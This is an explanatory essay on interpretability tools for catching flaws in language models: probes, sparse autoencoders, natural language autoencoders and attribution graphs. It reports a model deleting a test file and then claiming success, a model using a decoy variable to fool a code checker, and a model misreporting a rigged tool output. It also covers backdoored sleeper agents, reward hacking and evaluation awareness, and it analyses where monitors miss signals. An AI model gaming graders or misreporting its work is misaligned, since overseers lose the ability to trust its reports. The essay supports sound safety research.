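The probe flags a new activation *h* when φ·*h* exceeds a threshold. This takes so little computation that a company could check every token a model writes.

In 2024, Anthropic had an early success with probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained with a backdoor so that they wrote vulnerable code or insulted the user when a trigger appeared. Anthropic built the probes from prompts that contained nothing about the trigger or the bad behaviour. In one pair, the user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probes still predicted misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99, and they worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

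Anthropic's explanation is that whether the sleeper agents were about to misbehave was represented very prominently in their activations, along a single direction. A flaw that arises by accident may not leave such a clear signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), which tries probes on more realistic deception such as concealed insider trading, suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

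### Sparse autoencoders and reward hacking

A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labelled examples, approximates each activation as a weighted sum of learned directions *d*₁, *d*₂, …,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

in which almost all the weights are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, it does not reward features for making sense to people. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts in which each one is most active, and a label that fits those texts may fail on others.

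A monitor can also use the features without labels. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, did this to detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose, such as stuffing an answer with keywords that a grader looks for. They fine-tuned three small language models on mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples, then trained a linear classifier on the autoencoder features of the versions with 0% and 100% reward-hacking examples. For each response, they averaged the classifier's probability over the tokens and the last four layers, and raised an alarm if the average reached 0.5.

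They compared the alarms with the verdicts of GPT-4o, which read only the finished answers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were right with the share of hacks the monitor caught. A perfect score is 1.

| Reward-hacking examples in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
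| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that activations can often expose reward hacking even when the output looks harmless. These scores can't show that, because GPT-4o's verdicts served as the ground truth. If the monitor caught a hack that GPT-4o missed, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. The table shows that the two methods mostly agree. Finding out which is better would require labeling the responses independently of both.

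The classifier also learned to identify which version of the model produced the activations, not which responses were hacks. It may partly have learned to detect a general effect of the fine-tuning, which would be evidence about the model rather than the single run.

The monitor scores each token as the model writes it, so it can detect a flaw earlier than a judge of the output, which has to wait for the answer. How much this helps depends on the model. During written reasoning, Llama's scores started high and declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end.

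### Natural language autoencoders

Both methods so far produce numbers or labels. *LatentQA* instead trained a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary English, but this requires training examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, writes a description of an activation and tests it by trying to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

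An NLA has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description *z*, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss,

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

over many activations, each scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

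Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing *h̄* every time gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA gets this down to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a few paragraphs of English preserved most of the variation in the activations, though not all of it. Each NLA reads only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

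The loss does not require *z* to be true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on another model's summaries (written by Claude Opus 4.5) of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Afterwards they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

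### Hidden reasoning about a grader

During its training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that ruled out macros, Python and scripts. It used a macro anyway and began its script with an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's descriptions of the activations on those tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Other descriptions referred to what a grader would probably check, although the model's text never mentioned grading.

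Anyone who read the script could have seen that it claimed to contain no macros, directly contradicting the code below. The text did not show the motive. The false claim might have been a careless leftover, but the descriptions suggest an attempt to fool an automatic checker. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model wrote.

In a similar case, the same model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The text never referred to grading, but the descriptions of its activations did on about 10% of the tokens, and some described worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Awareness of grading is unsurprising here, because the instructions described how the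 model would earn its reward.

For its system card on a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic measured grader awareness in successive training snapshots of a somewhat different version of that model. Grader awareness became more common during training, mainly in coding tasks where the risk of exploiting the grader was high. A monitor of the written reasoning also recorded an increase but flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did. Probe scores were higher on transcripts where the NLA had found grader awareness. Sparse autoencoders did not find it. Anthropic suggests that they may have had no feature for such a complex concept, or that the labelling procedure failed to recognise it. All three internal methods read the model's activations, so whether the flaw was detected depended on the method as well as the level of description.

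### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The output showed the fault but not its cause. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

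Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions referred to the language of the eventual answer well before the model wrote any of it. They almost never referred to other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was probably not naming languages at random.

The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. This is among the most convincing cases in the paper because the researchers could check the training data without relying on the NLA.

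### Unverbalized evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

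To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A second language model graded whether each description referred to a test or benchmark, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

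They applied this measure to seven evaluations of alignment (whether a model acts as its makers intend) and nine of capability. In a comparison set of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the text contained no evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives two of these rates, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. On ordinary conversations from claude.ai, the rate was under 1%.

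The 5% line is not very secure. With only 50 Claude Code transcripts, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small grading errors also add up, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. Rates of 16% and 26% are much harder to explain this way, especially since the same procedure flagged so few ordinary conversations.

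Nobody can observe whether a model takes a situation to be a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

- They compared evaluations with real use, as described above. The measure was generally higher on evaluations.
- They steered the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs. The direction came from the difference between a prompt about testing and a matched control. On six evaluations, steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure and steering away from it lowered the measure.
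- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is weaker evidence than it may appear because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The upward shift shows that the NLA can read an inserted signal, but does not show that the signal was already there. The realism edits avoid this problem because they change only the prompt, but their effects were small.

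### Fifty tokens out of several thousand

On the blackmail test, the text showed more evaluation awareness than the activations did. The responses were several thousand tokens long, and the model mentioned suspecting a test in only a small part of each. A program that reads the whole text will find that passage, but sampling activations at 50 random tokens may easily miss it.

Suppose the telling passage takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response. The chance that a random token falls outside it is 1 − 20/4,000 = 0.995. The chance that at least one of 50 tokens falls inside it is

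1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

The monitor would therefore miss the passage in nearly four in five such transcripts. Reading activations at more tokens helps, but the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens to describe each one.

| Tokens read | Chance of hitting the passage | Text the verbalizer writes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 25,000 tokens |
| 300 | 78% | 150,000 tokens |
| 600 | 95% | 300,000 tokens |

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic read 300 tokens per transcript and reported the share that showed awareness, so a single stray description no longer decided the result.

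The blackmail test had another problem besides sampling. Even when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion, the descriptions did not mention it. The suspicion may have been represented at another layer, or the verbalizer may have left it out. The 22% is optimistic because it holds only if every token inside the passage reveals the model's awareness.

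The figures for Claude Mythos Preview contain a similar gap. Anthropic read the model's activations only at the colon that opens each of its turns, where the model often stores information about the coming response. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page on the system card, breaks down the results for simulated safety audits. Only the activations showed awareness in 6.5% of turns, only the text in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. The NLA therefore detected awareness in about a quarter of the 1.1% of turns where the text showed it. It may have missed some of the others because the model became suspicious only after the colon, as it wrote.

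Averaging neighbouring activations before a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes them would cover a long transcript with less compute. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that whether this works depends on how many tokens the signal spans. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Averaging over more tokens made the NLA more likely to reveal the invention, until the window grew wider than the invented passage. But when a model was hiding a secret word, the signal was strongest at the start of its turn, and any averaging diluted it.

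### NLAs make things up

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against that text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the assertions in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description had "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

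The descriptions were still informative. Another language model, which saw only the descriptions, answered classification questions about the source texts correctly 79% to 86% of the time. False details often have the right theme. In the singer example, the description had the wrong name but was right that the text was giving a name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes rather than relying on single claims, and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which they found were more often true. Deleting a true claim also usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

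These checks only test claims about the input text. An overseer mostly cares about claims about the model's reasoning, such as "this is a trick to fool the grader", and nobody has a transcript of the reasoning to check them against. Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction doesn't support such claims either. They imagine a description in which an activation responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

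Better training has helped only with the claims that people can check. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. But they told the judge not to reward or penalise claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not verify them.

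Confabulation affects the overall rates of evaluation awareness less than it affects the reading of a single transcript. If the verbalizer often made up references to tests at random, they would also be common in ordinary conversations, but they are rare there. However, its errors are not entirely random. A verbalizer that gets themes right and details wrong might well describe an exam question as a benchmark question. Because exam questions are more common in evaluations, the comparison with ordinary use doesn't rule out this kind of error.

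### What the measure of awareness measures

Šekrst and Geld have another objection to the evidence on evaluation awareness. They accept that some internal state differs between evaluations and real use, but argue that a state representing only a prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's format would respond to all three manipulations in the same way. The objection has some force, because the grader counted the phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. GPQA is a well-known set of science questions, and a model could recognise the style of such a question without concluding that anyone was testing it.

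Different measures of evaluation awareness also give different results. For Claude Mythos Preview, the probe's scores correlated only weakly with the NLA's results. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared probes, NLAs and a follow-up question asking the model how likely the conversation was to be an evaluation, and found that all three correlated weakly with one another. On simulated audits based on real programming sessions, the probe scores were about as low as for real sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question showed markedly more evaluation awareness than for real sessions. An overseer would therefore have judged these audits realistic using the probe, but not using either of the other methods.

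All three measures rose when the scenario was more suspicious, so each probably tracks something real. Anthropic leaves open whether they capture different aspects of awareness or are just noisy. Asking the follow-up question requires no access to the activations, but it may prompt the model to work out something it had not considered earlier, and it works only if the model answers honestly.

Models with a planted secret avoid the problem, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a particular word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models. NLAs have also helped uncover the motive of a model with a planted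 hidden objective. These results show that an NLA can reveal something a model's text conceals, but a secret word is much simpler to recover than a suspicion.

Bazzani and Mossing tested knowledge that a model had but could not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. It usually did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone, so the text contained evidence that Qwen3-8B was unable to use. An overseer may therefore sometimes gain more from having a more capable reader examine the text than from access to the activations.

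### Information that the model does not use

In the loan example, a probe could read ethnicity even from models that did not use it. Similarly, what any description finds in an activation may have no effect on the model's output. Mythos Preview's activations, for example, might have represented a grader without that representation affecting the script. As with the loan models, only an intervention can show whether it did.

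Several experiments of this kind gave positive results. In one, NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

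In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became more common. Making the word "penalty" more likely would not explain this, since the answers were numbers. But the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

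When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5 on training tasks, the model flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct and announced less often that it had followed the instructions. It also received lower rewards for behaviour. The effects were mostly on presentation, and misaligned behaviour did not increase dramatically.

Suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview had more worrying effects. It moderately increased misaligned behaviour during simulated audits, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This partly answers Šekrst and Geld. Whatever the suppressed directions represent, they influence how the model behaves in tests, so an overseer has reason to monitor them.

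But all of these experiments intervened on the model, and reading activations alone may not reveal what a behaviour depends on. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours and used edited prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

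They then asked another language model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It did no better with NLAs, sparse autoencoders or a question-answering tool for activations than with the transcript alone. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted flaws, but here their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour and seldom connected them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

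## Flaws that show only in how the answer is computed

Circuits show how a model uses its concepts, which matters when a flawed model and a sound one represent the same things. Suppose a user asks two models to check a calculation and says they got 4. Both models represent the problem and the 4. One solves the problem and compares its result with the user's. The other starts from the 4 and makes up steps that lead to it. A probe for "the user's answer" would fire on both models and miss the flaw, which is in how the second model uses the number.

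### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to get from one prompt to one token of its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build one.

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information within each token. The researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output, and a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of every later one. If *x*ₗ is the list of activations at layer *l*, the transcoder computes its features *a*ₗ and its estimate *ŷ*ₗ of the MLP's output as

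*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ) and *ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *D*ₖₗ *a*ₖ,

where *k* runs over the layers up to and including *l*, *E* and *D* are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

For each prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The input to each feature is then a simple sum. A source *s* contributes to a target *t* the amount

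*A*(*s*→*t*) = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*).

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "capital" feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.8 to the same feature. They contribute 1.2 and 0.8, for a total of 2.0. If "say Austin" has a threshold of 1.5, it fires, but it would not fire without the "Texas" feature.

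Even a short prompt can produce millions of such edges, so a program prunes the graph. It scales the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1 and puts them in a matrix *A*. The entries of *A*² then give the strength of two-step paths, those of *A*³ three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

Keeping only the nodes and edges that most influence the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

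Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects.

With the attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". The graph would trace the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it would not show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt".

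### Testing an account with interchange interventions

With attribution graphs, researchers start from the network, finding the parts that matter for an output and then working out what they do. They can also start from a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits. Either way, they have to check that the simple account is true of the complicated network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of what it means for such an account to be true. Geiger and colleagues point out that, in a sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since its weights and activations account for everything it does, but we still lack a simpler account that is accurate and not merely plausible.

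Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the value it would have had on a different input.

Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". One account is that the model first finds the state and then the state's capital, and that a certain group of features carries the state. The test has four steps:

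1. Run the model on the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and record the values of those features.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt, but replace the features' values with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same swap in the simple account. The state is now California, so the account predicts "Sacramento".
4. Check whether the model's output agrees.

Repeating this for many pairs of prompts gives a score, the interchange intervention accuracy:

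accuracy = (pairs on which the model and the account agree after the swap) / (pairs tested).

A fair test needs pairs for which the account predicts that the swap will change the answer. If the second city were Houston, the account would predict "Austin" with or without the swap, so a model that never represented the state would pass. When a concept is spread over many neurons, as it usually is, researchers also have to re-express the activations in new coordinates, swap the values there and convert the result back.

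Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made a very similar swap in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They suppressed Haiku's Texas features and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model output "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

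An intervention that changes the output as predicted is much stronger evidence than one that merely changes it. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many studies for identifying a component with a causal effect without working out what it does. They cite research on how GPT models recall facts, which found that locating the layers that carried a fact did not guarantee that intervening on those layers would edit it successfully.

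### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The attribution graph shows a different method, in which two paths run in parallel and nothing corresponds to carrying the 1. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", which gives a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

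The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be that total for the sum *x* + *y*. One part of it depends on *x* and another on *y*, so

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

Suppose a feature meant to detect sums of 5 fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Its total input then exceeds the threshold for both pairs. The total inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same amount, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature fires for a sum that isn't 5. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits first and combine them in a later step.

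Interventions on Haiku mostly confirmed the two paths. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the estimate near 92 hardly changed, but the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit one would get by adding 9 and 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Haiku also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In a list of citations, it used the entry to predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

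The answer 95 is right, so the flaw is in the explanation. It can't be detected from the text, because carrying the 1 is a sound method that also yields 95. Someone who tested thousands of sums might infer the real method from the pattern of errors, but not from a single correct sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. If so, the model isn't trying to mislead, and there is no particular reason to expect the mismatch only in arithmetic.

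### Working backwards from a user's hint

A model's false account of how it did a sum is harmless when the sum is right, but less so when a user relies on the model to check an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku cannot compute such a cosine directly. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The graph showed that features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed a feature for "4 divided by 5", which led to 0.8. The model had derived the 0.8 from the answer it was supposed to support. The figure alone would have raised little suspicion, since the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

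To check the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing those for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When they changed the number in the hint, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the right answer whatever the hint, though with some second-guessing.

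The changed-hint test needs only black-box access, so this flaw can be detected from behaviour as well as in the circuit. Similarly, cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph exposed the horse classifier's reliance on the tag. Unlike the behavioural test, the graph shows the step from the hint to the made-up cosine, and it does so in a single run rather than by comparing several.

When the problem came without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. Anyone who knew it had no calculator could catch the false claim in the text. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues don't rule out a computation that their method failed to capture.

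They also stress that they began with a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. And because graphs do not explain attention, they could not tell why the model used the hint. The cause may have been a general tendency to please users or something more specific to arithmetic. An overseer would need to know which it was to judge how far the flaw extends.

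### The rigged calculator

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such case. A user asked a simple arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code-execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons but also told it to report results accurately.

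The user asked for the tool's result and received a different number without being told. The transcript doesn't show why. The model might have garbled the 492, relied on its own arithmetic without properly taking in the tool's result, or deliberately presented its own answer as the tool's.

An NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later returned to that stored answer. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends in 91" were active across the original question, before the model called the tool. At the final answer, the model drew on both this stored result and an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, but more strongly on the stored result.

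The path from the question to the reported number was stronger than the path from the tool's output. This is good evidence that the number came from the question, because if the model had garbled the tool's 492, the main path would have run from the tool's output. Suppressing the "ends in 91" features and checking whether the model then reported 492 would strengthen the evidence.

The evidence about intent is weaker. NLA descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The timing gives this reading some support, because a model computes the activations on a token only after it has picked that token, so whatever the NLA read there could not have caused the choice of 491.

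It could, however, have affected what came next, since the model could still have added a sentence about the discrepancy once its activations represented one. The graph traces how the model produced the number but does not explain why it left the discrepancy out. Graphs are generally poor at explaining omissions because they contain only active features. Lindsey and colleagues met the same problem when a trick prompt got Haiku to start giving bomb-making instructions. The graph showed what produced the words but not why the refusal features had not activated.

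The earlier descriptions don't mention deception, but that isn't conclusive either. An NLA reads one layer, and in the blackmail test it missed suspicions that the model had stated in its text.

Whether the model lied also depends on what lying means, which is a question for Marr's computational level. If lying requires a plan, the evidence mostly suggests that the model didn't lie. If a model lies whenever it represents a report as inaccurate and leaves it uncorrected, the NLA descriptions at the answer token are evidence of a lie, but weak evidence, because NLAs invent too many details. Better circuit tracing could show more about what the model represented and when, but it couldn't determine which definition is right.

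### Circuits as a last resort

A flaw that affects a model's answer must do so through the computation that produces the answer, so a complete trace of that computation has to include the flaw. Text and probes give no such guarantee, because a model can leave a motive out of its text and a probe can find a concept that the model does not use. Overseers therefore have a reason to examine circuits when they find no flaw at any other level.

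The argument is sound for a monitor with unlimited time and skill. A real overseer can't read billions of multiplications, so they need a summary. The argument then holds only if a compact circuit exists, if it is unique or rival circuits at least agree about the flaw, and if someone can find it with acceptable effort.

### Whether a compact circuit exists

The "circuit hypothesis" is the idea that networks might implement their capabilities through small circuits (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*). The evidence for it is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The next section describes a case in which seven analyses found no compact mechanism.

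Compactness is also a matter of degree. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym-completion prompt to different sizes. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 27 nodes in an afternoon, but that graph leaves out over 40% of the input by this measure. For the cosine problem, a few strong paths were enough to expose the flaw. The religious bias in Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals, however, would probably contribute so little to any one decision that pruning would remove it.

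A graph also covers only one prompt, while a flaw may appear on many. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read general circuits from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. They found many strong connections between features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect on what the model does. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed many of these connections, but it also made some extremely weak ones look important.

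### Whether the circuit is unique

Two different accounts of how a network computes its answer can both pass every interchange intervention. Suppose a small network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with one neuron for each number and an output that sums them. One account is that the network first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. To test this, we treat the neurons for *a* and *b* together as the variable "*a* + *b*" and swap in their values from another input. The output changes exactly as the account predicts, so the account scores 100%. But the account that the network first computes *b* + *c* and then adds *a* also scores 100% when we treat the neurons for *b* and *c* as the variable.

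A circuit's location can also be ambiguous. Suppose component A alone can produce an answer, and so can components B and C together. If only A is flawed, an auditor who finds B and C but not A will declare the model sound, because B and C fully reproduce the behaviour.

The tools add to the ambiguity. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders, one for each layer. On a prompt asking which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features at the first layer. Its graph was easier to read, but it hid a loop, possibly present in the real model, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other.

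Such differences, like which two numbers a network adds first, often don't matter to an overseer, but they do when one account of the computation is innocent and the other is not. In the loan example, suppose that every postcode in the test set with many minority residents also has a high rate of past defaults. An auditor could then label the same feature "minority area" or "high-default area", and every swap between test applications would fit both labels. To decide between them, the auditor would need applications from postcodes that have one property but not the other. More detail about the circuit would not help, because the ambiguity comes from the choice of inputs.

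### What it costs to find one

The number of possible circuits doubles with each added component. Even the pruned graph with 55 nodes has 2⁵⁵, or about 36 million billion, subsets of nodes. A computer that tested a million a second would need more than 1,100 years to try them all.

Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as removing components one at a time for as long as the behaviour persists. With components A, B and C above, this search might remove A first, since B and C can still produce the answer. It could then remove neither B nor C, so it would stop at two components, although A alone would have been enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is part of the research into automated searches with provable guarantees.

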